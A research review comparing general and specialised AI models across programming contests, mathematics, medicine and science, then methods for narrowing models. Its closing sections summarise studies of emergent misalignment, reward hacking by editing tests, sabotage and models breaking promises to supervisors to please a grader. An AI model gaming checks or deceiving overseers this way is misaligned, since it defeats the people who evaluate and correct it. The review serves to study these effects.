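When researchers add a task to a network's training, they can either add data for it, which increases the total, or keep the total fixed, which leaves less data for every other task. Both choices are valid, but a result found under one may not hold under the other.

In practice, a company can spend far more on a system that a hundred million people will use for everything than on one that a few thousand will use for a single job. A specialised system that performs better at equal cost may therefore still lose to a general one with a thousand times the budget. The better approach can also change as budgets grow. Longpre and colleagues compared ways to build a 2-billion-parameter model for one language. Fine-tuning an existing multilingual model was better at first, but training from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. This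 comparison leaves out the cost of the multilingual model, which is reasonable if somebody else has already paid for it.

The single-task networks in these experiments mostly share the design of the general networks they are compared with. This isolates the effect of adding tasks, but it also removes one of a specialist's main advantages, which is a design made for its task, like AlphaFold's. A specialist with such a design could do better than any of the single-task networks in these experiments.

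## Tests of general models against specialised ones

Users choose between finished systems, which can differ in design, data, age and price all at once. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) wrote that the most competent AI systems in any particular domain were general. That is largely right for programming, mathematics and most work with text, but wrong for predicting protein structure, forecasting weather and playing chess.

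Michaud and colleagues also point out that most new domain-specific models are general models with extra training. "Specialist" can mean three things. A scratch-trained specialist, such as AlphaFold, was trained mainly on data about its own domain. A fine-tuned specialist is a general model that its developers trained further on one kind of task. An equipped specialist is a general model with unchanged parameters that has been given special instructions, tools or a procedure for choosing among its answers. Some systems are both fine-tuned and equipped. If a fine-tuned or equipped specialist beats a general model, that is a reason to specialise general models rather than do without them.

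### Programming

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a yearly programming contest for school students. Contestants get six problems over two five-hour days. Each problem is worth 100 points, divided among subtasks of different difficulty. Contestants may each submit up to 50 programs per problem.

In 2024 OpenAI entered a specialised model, o1-ioi, in the International Olympiad in Informatics. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how the company trained its general reasoning model o1 further with reinforcement learning on programming problems and designed a contest strategy by hand. For each subtask, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 candidate programs. It also wrote test inputs, and the system grouped programs that gave the same outputs. The system then used a scoring formula, tuned on past contests, to rank the groups and choose what to submit.

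The system scored 213 points out of 600, which placed it in the 49th percentile of contestants. Submitting 50 of its programs at random would have scored about 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50, the same system scored 362, just above the gold-medal threshold, so it had often written good programs but failed to select them.

OpenAI later gave the same six problems to o3, a newer general model, which scored 395.64 with the normal limit of 50 submissions. The engineers sampled 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to produce. They did not split the problems into subtasks or group the outputs. During training, o3 had learned to write a slow but simple program and check a faster program's answers against it, which replaced part of the hand-built strategy used for o1-ioi.

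Results on Codeforces, a website that rates programmers much as chess federations rate players, show how much each step contributed:

| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1 with extra training on programming | 1807 |
| The same, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 |
| The same, with the full contest strategy (o1-ioi) | 2214 |
| o3 | 2724 |

Specialised training added 134 points and hand-built selection added another 407, which put the specialist far ahead of the general model it came from. The specialist still lost to o3, a general model trained with more reinforcement learning. Because o3 was also newer, the comparison does not separate the effect of breadth from those of age and amount of training. OpenAI did not report results for a contest version of o3, which might have done better still.

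OpenAI stopped building models specifically for programming contests, at least for a while. In 2025 it entered a group of general-purpose models in the IOI and ranked sixth against 330 human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*. That September its models solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), where the best human team solved 11. OpenAI said it had trained no model specifically for the ICPC and used no special selection procedure, in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). At the 2026 AtCoder World Tour Finals, an OpenAI model with a small program around it scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports this result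 and says OpenAI stressed that it had trained for none of these contests. OpenAI had trained specifically for its 2024 entry.

In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) specialised two of NVIDIA's general models by fine-tuning them on worked solutions to contest problems. They then built GenCorrect, a procedure that generates up to 200 programs, submits ten that differ from one another, and feeds the scores into the next round. The larger specialised model, Ultra-CC, attempted the problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) during the contest itself, under the same limits on time, submissions and internet access as the students. It scored 535.4 out of 600, compared with 498.27 for the best human.

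How much of this came from specialisation is clearer from single attempts at the 2025 problems, with no GenCorrect:

| Model | Share of points on IOI 2025, one attempt |
|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano (general) | 21.7% |
| Nano-CC (fine-tuned on DeepSeek-V4-Flash's solutions) | 48.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (general) | 45.5% |
| Ultra-CC, fine-tuned on DeepSeek-V4-Flash's solutions | 50.7% |
| Ultra-CC, fine-tuned on GLM-5.2's solutions | 59.4% |
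| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (general) | 55.3% |
| GLM-5.2 (general) | 66.0% |

Fine-tuning helped every model that received it, the small one most. But the specialists would not have reached these scores without broader models to learn from, since the worked solutions they were trained on came from other companies' general models. On this contest, each of those general models still outscored the specialists trained on its solutions, though on another test, LiveCodeBench Pro, both specialists outscored DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

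General models have since passed Ultra-CC's result. In November, Vals AI's *IOI* (2026) reported perfect scores for Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra on three years of olympiad problems, including those of 2026. Each model worked inside OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent, and submitted one final program per problem without seeing any scores beforehand. It isn't clear that Ultra-CC was ahead of general models even in August. Its 535.4 points are 89% of the total for 2026 alone, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model from that summer, averages 91% over the three years.

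### Mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems worth seven points each, and contestants must write full proofs. *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes two specialised systems that Google DeepMind used to attempt that year's problems. AlphaProof combined a pretrained language model with a learning method previously used to master chess and Go. It searched for proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and trained on each proof it found. AlphaGeometry 2 paired a language model, trained from scratch on computer-generated geometry data, with a program that deduces what follows from a diagram.

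AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 out of 42 at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of gold. They solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds, but some of the others took up to three days. Students get two sessions of four and a half hours. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and neither system solved either of the two combinatorics problems.

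A year later, a version of Google's general model Gemini scored 35. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the model read the problems and wrote its proofs in English, and finished within the students' time limit. OpenAI's entry also solved five of the six problems. Its researcher Alexander Wei, quoted by Willison, credited general-purpose reinforcement learning rather than "narrow, task-specific methodology".

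These results do not clearly show that generalists beat specialists, though they are often described that way. The scores of 28 and 35 come from different tests, because the problems change each year. Google's entry was also partly a specialist, since it had extra training on theorem-proving, a collection of good solutions to consult and hints about olympiad problems. Ordinary general models did badly, and none of the publicly available ones that researchers tried scored above 13, according to Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Chatbots Claim Gold at International Math Olympiad*. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reports that a specialist, the start-up Harmonic, published Lean proofs for five of the six problems, as many as Google's and OpenAI's models each solved.

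By 2026 both general and specialised systems had achieved perfect scores on maths Olympiad problems. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that RedNote, a Chinese social media company, scored a perfect 42 with the lightest language model in its new family. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей* (2026), adds that the investor Deedy Das gave the problems to four more systems, all of which scored 42. Three came from the makers of general models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI) and one from Axiom, a start-up that builds a specialised theorem prover. Seven of the 666 human contestants had a perfect score.

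*From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (Axiom, 2026) reports that Axiom's prover solved all 12 problems of the December 2025 Putnam exam for university students, eight of them within the exam time. An exam on which every system gets full marks can't rank general systems against specialised ones, and AI systems have since moved on to proving open conjectures. Formal provers still offer proofs that a computer can check, so nobody has to trust the model or hire an expert to read them. General models can also offer this if they write their proofs in Lean.

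### Finance and medicine

In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg introduced BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters. Bloomberg trained it from scratch on roughly equal parts financial documents and general text, using 512 processors for about 53 days. GPT-4 appeared the same month. Later that year Xianzhi Li and colleagues compared the two models in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* GPT-4 correctly answered about 76% of questions that required calculation from company reports, and BloombergGPT about 43%. But simpler models trained on labelled examples were better than GPT-4 at picking out the names of people and organisations in loan agreements.

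A company that spent millions on its own financial model could find that a general model such as GPT-4, available to anybody for a few cents a question, performed better on most tasks. GPT-4 was probably a far larger model than the specialised one, with a far larger budget, so the result doesn't show that financial data are useless for financial tasks.

Medicine followed a similar course, except that its specialised models were fine-tuned from general ones rather than trained from scratch. Google trained its general model PaLM 2 further on medical material to make Med-PaLM 2, which in May 2023 correctly answered 86.5% of the questions in MedQA, a test modelled on the US medical licensing exam. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft reached 90.2% with GPT-4, without further medical training. Their method, Medprompt,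 showed the model similar practice questions, had it reason step by step, asked each question several times with the answer options shuffled, and took the most common answer. GPT-4 scored about 82% when simply asked the questions. Medprompt therefore specialised GPT-4 through prompting rather than training, and most of the method would work equally well for law or engineering. A year later, Nori's group found that o1-preview, an early version of o1, reached 96% on the same test without Medprompt.

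Medical fine-tuning has a poor record even when medical language models are compared with the general models they were made from. Daniel Jeong and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, choosing the best prompt for each model separately. Given a few example questions, the medical models were clearly better in 12% of cases, clearly worse in 38% and about equal in the rest. The general models had presumably already been trained on a lot of medical text.

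Specialised models have beaten general ones on tasks that use hospital records, which are private and were not in the general models' training data. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (2025), Lavender Jiang and colleagues at New York University trained models called Lang1 on a mixture of web text and 80 billion tokens of clinical notes. They then fine-tuned the models to predict outcomes such as whether a patient would return within 30 days or whether an insurer would refuse a claim. The version with a billion parameters beat general models up to 70 times its size that had received the same fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, both general and clinical models did poorly on four of the five tasks.

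In text-based fields, a specialised model needs data that a general model lacks in order to outperform it. General models have usually learned from exam questions and company reports, which are on the web, but a particular hospital's records of which patients came back are not on the web.

### Proteins, weather and chess

Specialised models are strongest where the data aren't text. CASP is a contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. In the 2020 round, AlphaFold's median score was 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers regard about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement. No chatbot competes with AlphaFold by reasoning about a protein sequence in words, though a general agent can run AlphaFold as a tool.

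Within molecular biology, AlphaFold's history also offers some evidence in favour of broader systems. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, extended the system from proteins to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Its makers reported that it was more accurate than programs designed only to fit small molecules to proteins, and than those designed only for proteins bound to DNA or RNA. It was still specialised compared with a language model.

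Google DeepMind's weather model GraphCast (2023) learned from about four decades of weather records and produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single machine. It was more accurate than the European weather centre's leading physics simulation on 90% of 1,380 measures, each a combination of a quantity, a height and a forecast length. Microsoft's Aurora (2025) is broader, though its base model is general only within earth science. Cristian Bodnar and colleagues pretrained it on over a million hours of varied weather and climate data, then fine-tuned specialised versions for air pollution, ocean waves, the tracks of hurricanes and other tropical cyclones, and detailed local weather. These versions did better in all four areas than the forecasts that official agencies were using.

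The specialised chess engine Stockfish is rated above 3,500 on computer chess lists, while the highest human rating ever is 2,882. When the data science site Kaggle held a chess tournament for general language models in August 2025, o3 won, and the former world champion Magnus Carlsen put its strength at around 1,200, the level of a casual club player. Newer general models may well play better. But chess has exact rules, and a program can check millions of positions a second, so specialised search has an advantage that broad knowledge doesn't replace.

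These fields all have a large archive in a fixed format and an exact measure of success. Their inputs, such as pressure readings on a global grid, rarely appear in a language model's training text. Training on text about Roman history does not help a model forecast air pressure, so a language model gains too little from transfer to make up for lacking a purpose-built design.

### Scientific foundation models

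Developers in many sciences have tried to copy the success of language models by pretraining one large "foundation model" on all the data in their field, then fine-tuning it for each task. In *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* (2024), Zongzhe Xu and colleagues tested this approach in genomics, satellite imaging and time-series forecasting. For each task, they trained a simple network on that task's data alone and carefully tuned its design and settings. These networks matched or beat the latest foundation models in all three fields.

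The finding still holds in parts of biology. Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues (2025) tested five foundation models on predicting how cells respond when researchers switch genes on or off, and none beat deliberately simple formulas, one of which just adds up the effects of the separate changes. In genomics, Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome (2025) matched or beat the best rival in nearly all its tests of predicting what a mutation does. AlphaGenome learned directly from laboratory measurements rather than by filling in hidden stretches of DNA.

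Specialised systems do not always beat general pretrained ones. Aurora, a foundation model, beat established systems in several kinds of forecast. TabPFN, a network that Noah Hollmann and colleagues (2025) pretrained on millions of artificial tables, takes seconds to beat carefully tuned conventional methods on real tables of up to 10,000 rows. Success may depend on how closely pretraining matches the later task. Aurora is trained on the movement of the same atmosphere it later forecasts, and TabPFN is trained on the same kind of task it later performs. Training a model to fill in missing DNA, by contrast, may teach it little about what happens when a gene is switched off.

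### Specialists in a market

In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built an artificial market in which an agent with every tool could take over from competitors with one tool each. The agents are all copies of one language model with fixed parameters, and they differ only in their instructions and the tools they may use.

At each step of a problem, every agent whose instructions fit the situation enters an auction, and the highest bidder acts. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and collects any reward its action earns. Suppose B acts after A with a bid of 3, and C acts after B with a bid of 5. B pays 3 to A and receives 5 from C, so it makes a profit of 2 for leaving the problem in a state where C bid more than B had. All agents also pay rent. Agents that run out of money disappear, and rich ones produce slightly altered copies of themselves.

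Qi and colleagues tested agents on questions about company filings. Most agents had one of four tools, such as a search of the US register of filings or of the web. The researchers then added an agent with all four. It multiplied briefly around the eleventh and twelfth tasks, then fell back to a single copy and stayed there, while the groups specialising in the filings register and in web search grew to between five and eight copies each. The researchers attribute this to the agents' instructions, which became sharper for the specialists as they evolved but turned into a long list of diluted advice for the generalist.

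That is evidence for dividing up work, and much weaker evidence for specialised models. Every agent in the market relied on the same general model, so all of them were equipped specialists. The number of copies also measures success in this particular market, not accuracy. On accuracy the results are mixed:

| Task | Population of specialised agents, average run | One agent with full access |
|---|---|---|
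| Questions on company filings | 52.5% | 45.0% |
| Competition mathematics (Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters) | 43.9% | 51.9% |

In mathematics, the claim that the population beats the single agent relies on the population's best run, which reached 57.0%. A third task was to arrange calculations on a computer chip to use little time and energy. A single general agent scored 43.1 and the population, made up of copies of the same model, scored 39.3, where lower is better. DOSA, a method that engineers designed for this problem, scored 80.2. The gap between DOSA and the single agent was much larger than the gap between the single agent and the population.

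### What else differs between the systems

Sorted by kind of specialist, the main comparisons look like this. The last column gives the most important difference apart from specialisation.

| Kind of specialist | Comparison | Specialist | General model | Other difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratch-trained | BloombergGPT and GPT-4, financial calculations | 43% | 76% | GPT-4 probably had a much larger budget |
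| Scratch-trained | Stockfish and o3, chess rating | over 3,500 | about 1,200 | Stockfish searches millions of positions; the ratings come from different sources |
| Fine-tuned | Nano-CC and Nemotron 3 Ultra, IOI 2025 | 48.5% | 45.5% | The general model is far larger |
| Fine-tuned | Ultra-CC and GLM-5.2, IOI 2025 | 59.4% | 66.0% | GLM-5.2 wrote the specialist's training examples |
| Fine-tuned and equipped | o1-ioi and o3, IOI 2024 | 213 points | 395.64 points | o3 was newer and had more training |
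| Fine-tuned and equipped | Ultra-CC and Gemini 4 Argon, IOI 2026 | 89% | 100% | The specialist had 50 scored submissions per problem |
| Equipped | GPT-4 with and without Medprompt, MedQA | 90.2% | about 82% | Medprompt asks each question several times |

Specialising a given model usually improves it, as with o1-ioi, Nano-CC and Medprompt, although the medical models that Jeong and colleagues tested suggest that it does not always. The general models that beat specialists were mostly newer, larger or better funded. Someone choosing a tool today can ignore why a general model performs better, but these differences are confounders for a researcher who wants to know whether breadth itself improves performance. Few tests of finished systems remove them.

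Unequal computing power is the hardest difference to remove from these comparisons, because companies seldom disclose how much they used. Ultra-CC's live run used up to 760 processors at a time, which over ten hours of contest comes to at most 7,600 processor-hours, or about 1,270 per problem. Google and OpenAI published no such figure for their 2025 olympiad entries. Differences in computing power may explain much of the gap between those entries and the public models that scored 13 or less.

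Another problem is that a model may have seen the test questions in training. *MathArena* (2025) found signs of this in most leading models for the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest that many developers used as a benchmark. This probably inflates general models' scores more, since they train on more of the web, while careful developers of a specialised model can remove the test questions from its smaller training set. Testing models on new contest problems avoids this. Vals AI uses three years of IOI problems for this reason, and the 2026 problems came out only after the models were trained. Many models scored lowest on the 2026 problems, perhaps because they had seen the older ones or because the new ones were harder. Gemini 4 Argon's perfect score on the 2026 problems can't be the result of having seen them in training.

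### Cost

The strongest argument for small specialised models is their lower running cost. Nano-CC uses about 3 billion parameters for each token it produces and Nemotron 3 Ultra uses 55 billion, so Nano-CC needs roughly an eighteenth of the computation per token. With a single attempt at each problem, Nano-CC still did slightly better on IOI 2025. This difference in computation saves a lot of money for a company with one well-defined task and many cases to process.

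The comparison with the best general models is less favourable. They solve a whole olympiad problem for a few dollars:

| General model | IOI score, average of three years | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | $5.31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | $6.50 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.89% | $1.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.17% | $7.98 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 55.56% | $0.20 |

Small general models are also cheap, so a specialised model has to beat GPT-6 Luna at 20 cents as well as GPT-6 Astra at $6.50. It also has to recover the cost of developing it. Suppose a firm spends $100,000 on tuning a small model, which then handles each case for 20 cents when a general model of the same quality would charge $1.20. The firm breaks even after 100,000 cases. If the general model's price had fallen to 40 cents by the time the tuning was finished, the firm would need 500,000 cases. Price cuts of that size do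 happen. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, scores higher than GPT-5.6 Sol at less than a sixth of the cost.

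## Experiments on narrowing a system and on what broad training does to its goals

A company that wants a small specialised model can train one from scratch on its own task or cut down an existing general model. Michaud and colleagues tested both approaches. They wanted narrow systems partly for their lower cost and partly for safety. A coding assistant that knows nothing about pathogens can't help anyone misuse them, and a small network may be easier to understand and check. These safety benefits depend on whether the unwanted abilities are really gone, and on whether training for one task changes how a model behaves on others.

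### A narrow skill that needed broader training

Michaud and colleagues designed an artificial problem in which learning the parts of a task might help a network learn the whole. Each example is a string of ones and zeros, in which some digits are switches and the rest are data. Each switch has its own fixed group of data digits, which the network must learn from examples. When one switch is on, the network must determine whether that switch's group contains an odd number of ones. When several are on, it must do the same for the total number of ones in their groups.

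Suppose there are three switches, and their groups read 101, 100 and 111. The number of ones is even in the first group and odd in the other two. With all three switches on, there are six ones, so the answer is "even". A network that has learned the three parts can reach this answer without counting all nine digits, because two odd numbers and an even one always add up to an even total.

The main experiment had four switches and 64 data digits, and the combined task depended on 16 of those digits, in four groups of four. The researchers trained 40 networks on equal numbers of examples of the combined task and each of its four parts. Of these, 27 learned the combined task, most of them within 200 million examples, even though it made up only a fifth of the training examples. Another 40 networks were trained on the combined task alone, and none had learned it after two billion examples.

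The combined task is hard to learn directly because a rule that uses 15 of the 16 correct digits is still right only half the time, so a network gets almost no sign that it is getting closer. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 digits from 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. Once a network has learned the four parts, it only has to combine four answers. This explanation also fits the finding that networks with a second hidden layer, which could combine the answers from the first, learned faster and more reliably. With a single hidden layer, 19 of 40 networks succeeded, and widening that layer to match the larger network's number of parameters did not help (16 of 40).

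Michaud and colleagues suggest that the same effect may partly explain why general models do so well at many narrow tasks. They also call their problem "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars do not need to learn from a broad range of text. The networks in their experiment needed practice on the four components of their own task, but the experiment included no unrelated tasks. It is therefore good evidence for teaching a specialist the simpler skills its job depends on, but not for teaching it unrelated subjects.

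### Cutting down a general model

If some skills need broad training, a developer could train a general model first and then narrow it by pruning or distillation. Pruning deletes parts of the trained network, and developers usually train it further afterwards to recover lost performance. Distillation trains a new, smaller network to imitate the outputs of the larger one.

Michaud and colleagues first compared these methods on pictures of handwritten digits, with the narrow task of recognising only even ones. The general network had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons each. They asked how small a network could be, and how few examples it could need, and still reach 97% accuracy. Pruning beat both distillation and training from scratch, and was the only one of the three that could reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

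Michaud and colleagues then tried to make a language model that only had to predict Python code. They pruned Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters, and compared it with new networks that either learned from the code directly or imitated a larger Llama model. For a given size and amount of new data, the pruned model was substantially better. They call this finding tentative because they did not adjust the training settings for each size of network. The comparison also leaves out the training that Llama had already received. That is reasonable for a company that can download Llama for free, but the result doesn't show that pruning requires the least computation for someone who would have to train the general model first.

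The choice of which parts of Llama to remove made surprisingly little difference. The researchers estimated how much each part contributed to predicting Python and deleted the least useful parts first. Deleting parts at random initially did more damage, but further training closed the gap. In one comparison, the carefully pruned model returned to the original loss of about 1.3, and the randomly pruned one reached 1.301. The ability to predict Python does not seem to depend on a separate set of neurons that a developer could keep while discarding the rest, or at least this method did not find one.

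A model can become smaller without becoming narrower, and there is little evidence on whether pruning removes a model's other skills. Michaud and colleagues checked for leftover skills in their parity networks, which they trained on two unrelated combined tasks and then pruned to keep one. In many cases the other task partly came back after a little retraining, though this varied a lot with the network's random starting values. When they first trained the network on the wanted task with a penalty that pushed whole neurons towards zero, they could remove more neurons, and the unwanted task did not come back. But they did not test whether the pruned digit network could still recognise odd numbers, or whether the pruned Llama could still write about history or chemistry, which they list as a limitation. This gap matters more for safety than for cost, because a smaller model saves a company money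 whatever else it can still do.

Developers might get cleaner separation by planning for it from the start, as in *EMO*, whose training method grouped experts by subject. In July 2026 Anthropic described a related method, modular pretraining, which confines knowledge with both harmful and legitimate uses to particular modules of a language model. Developers can then turn these modules on for a vetted biologist and off for everyone else.

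Michaud and colleagues end by asking what makes a model general. It may have learned many separate circuits, each suited to a particular task, in which case a developer should in principle be able to move the relevant circuits into a small network and get an equally good specialist. But if the model's intelligence comes from a single unified algorithm, it could be hard to make a narrow system as strong as a general one. Their pruning results don't settle this. Separate circuits can share the same neurons, so failing to find neurons dedicated to Python is not evidence of a single algorithm.

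### Filtering the training data

Developers can also leave unwanted material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing text relevant to biological threats. The models knew much less about the subject and showed no measurable loss of unrelated abilities. This ignorance withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. But the models could still use dangerous information given in the prompt, so filtering is less effective for a model that can search the web.

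Filtering seems to work less well for hacking. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said that it had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data. According to The Next Web's report *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Filtering removed only about a sixth of the gain over the previous Kimi model, which had scored 33%.

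This is probably because hacking draws on ordinary programming. A model that can find and fix a fault in a program already has most of what it needs to exploit one. The parity experiment supports this, since networks trained on the parts learned the combined task far more easily. By contrast, a model can't easily work out facts about a particular pathogen from general biology, so filtering is a good way to remove specialised knowledge of that kind. But a developer who wants a strong programming model that can't hack will probably have to accept one that is somewhat worse at programming.

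### Unlearning

Filtering requires a developer to know before pretraining what to leave out, whereas unlearning tries to remove an ability from a finished model by further training. In *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone build weapons, along with an unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text. The method lowered the open model Zephyr-7B's score on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing would score 25%. The model's score on the broader MMLU test fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

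Much of the knowledge was still there, however. Later the same year, in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Jakub Łucki and colleagues recovered most of the hazardous abilities from models treated with this method by fine-tuning them on just ten examples unrelated to the hazardous subject. A low test score after unlearning can therefore mean that the model has stopped producing the answers but still has the information. This matters especially for models that anyone can download and retrain.

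Distillation may remove abilities that unlearning only suppresses. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Bruce Lee and colleagues trained a fresh network to imitate a model that had undergone unlearning. The new network picked up the abilities the old one still displayed, but not the suppressed ones. Their strongest version resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation, though they showed this on small artificial language and arithmetic tasks. Michaud and colleagues found distillation less efficient than pruning, but they only measured performance on the wanted task. If the aim is to remove dangerous skills, starting with a blank network may be worth the extra computation, since a pruned model begins with everything the original had learned.

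### Narrow training with broad effects

The usual way to make a specialist from a general model is to fine-tune it, which adds skill at one task without trying to remove other abilities. Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that this can also change a model's behaviour in areas unrelated to the task. In *Emergent Misalignment*, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, it gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

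In control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect. Neither did fine-tuning on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class, so the flaws alone were not enough to cause the effect. One plausible reading is that the original examples showed an assistant secretly harming its user, and that training on them strengthened a general tendency to act like that assistant.

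In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues found that training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up dangerous sports had the same kind of effect as training on insecure code. Up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. In a follow-up, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, they tried to train a model to give bad medical advice but otherwise behave normally. They managed it only by adding a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects. Without that penalty, training produced a broadly misaligned model, which fitted the data with a smaller change to the network.

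These experiments complicate the case for specialisation. A fine-tuned model may have a narrow job, but it can still answer questions about politics, medicine and the future of humanity, and narrow training can alter all of those answers. A network trained from scratch on code alone would have no such answers to corrupt. But the training data in these experiments were deliberately harmful, so the results don't show that fine-tuning a model on accurate legal contracts would make it behave harmfully. The damage is also often easy to repair. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour.

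Flawed scoring can have a similar effect without anyone choosing harmful examples. In reinforcement learning, a system may score highly without doing the task, for example by editing the tests that check its code. Researchers call this reward hacking. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model hints about such tricks and then trained it on some of the company's real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage in tests unrelated to cheating. Their paper, *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, reports that standard safety training on chat conversations then made the model behave well in chats, but it remained misaligned when working as an agent.

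Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more diverse, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The last works because a model with permission to cheat is not learning to defy anyone. This resembles Betley and colleagues' control, in which the user asked for insecure code for a security class. Diverse safety training is the most relevant remedy here because it reduced misalignment by making training broader.

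Other teams have found weaker effects. The UK government's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment on open models with up to 120 billion parameters. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that the models learned to cheat consistently, but that only some wider misalignment followed. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that models trained only with reinforcement learning cheated but showed no extreme misbehaviour. So reward hacking can lead to much broader misconduct, but it doesn't always, and researchers can't yet predict when it will.

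Cheating spreads more readily. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes models that learned to cheat on one narrow task during reinforcement learning and then also cheated on two general programming tests, HumanEval and LeetCode. They cheated less on LeetCode, which is harder, possibly because cheating successfully is harder there too. In two models, cheating began when genuine performance stopped improving, and in two others when it fell. Developers therefore can't assume that a bad habit learned in narrow training will stay confined to the task that taught it.

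Good behaviour learned in training can also carry over to other situations. OpenAI's Jagadeesh and colleagues reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios designed to reward traits such as truthfulness improved a model's conduct on several broader tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL* (2026), Samyani and Jozdien reproduced the main results on an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, including better conduct in domains left out of training. Their results on two newer models were much weaker, perhaps because those models had less room to improve or needed better training data.

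### Reward-seeking over one training run

A model can reward-hack from habit, for example by always skipping difficult tests, without being a reward-seeker. A reward-seeker is hard to detect from behaviour, because it acts like a helpful model whenever helping earns a high score.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to separate the two. They took copies of a model and fine-tuned each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents stated that the grader (the automated process that scores the model's work) preferred one style of Python code, while users preferred another. For a second copy, they swapped the two preferences. If $R$ is how often a copy uses the first style, the measure is

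$$R(\text{grader prefers it, users don't}) - R(\text{users prefer it, grader doesn't})$$

A model that ignores both preferences scores about zero, one that follows users scores below zero, and one that follows the grader scores above zero. The two preferences must conflict because in earlier trials, when the researchers told models only what one party wanted, the models tended to infer that everyone else wanted it too.

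To check the method, they trained one model to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks it mostly did so, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had independently trained to reward-hack. Over that training, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

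Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They made 36 fine-tuned copies of each version and tested them on 14 sets of programming tasks. On average, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. The results changed much less across versions when the conflict was between two of those other parties, so growing attention to authority in general would not explain the trend.

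They also tested honesty. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but can only finish the job by using it. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents state that the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents state that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
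| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

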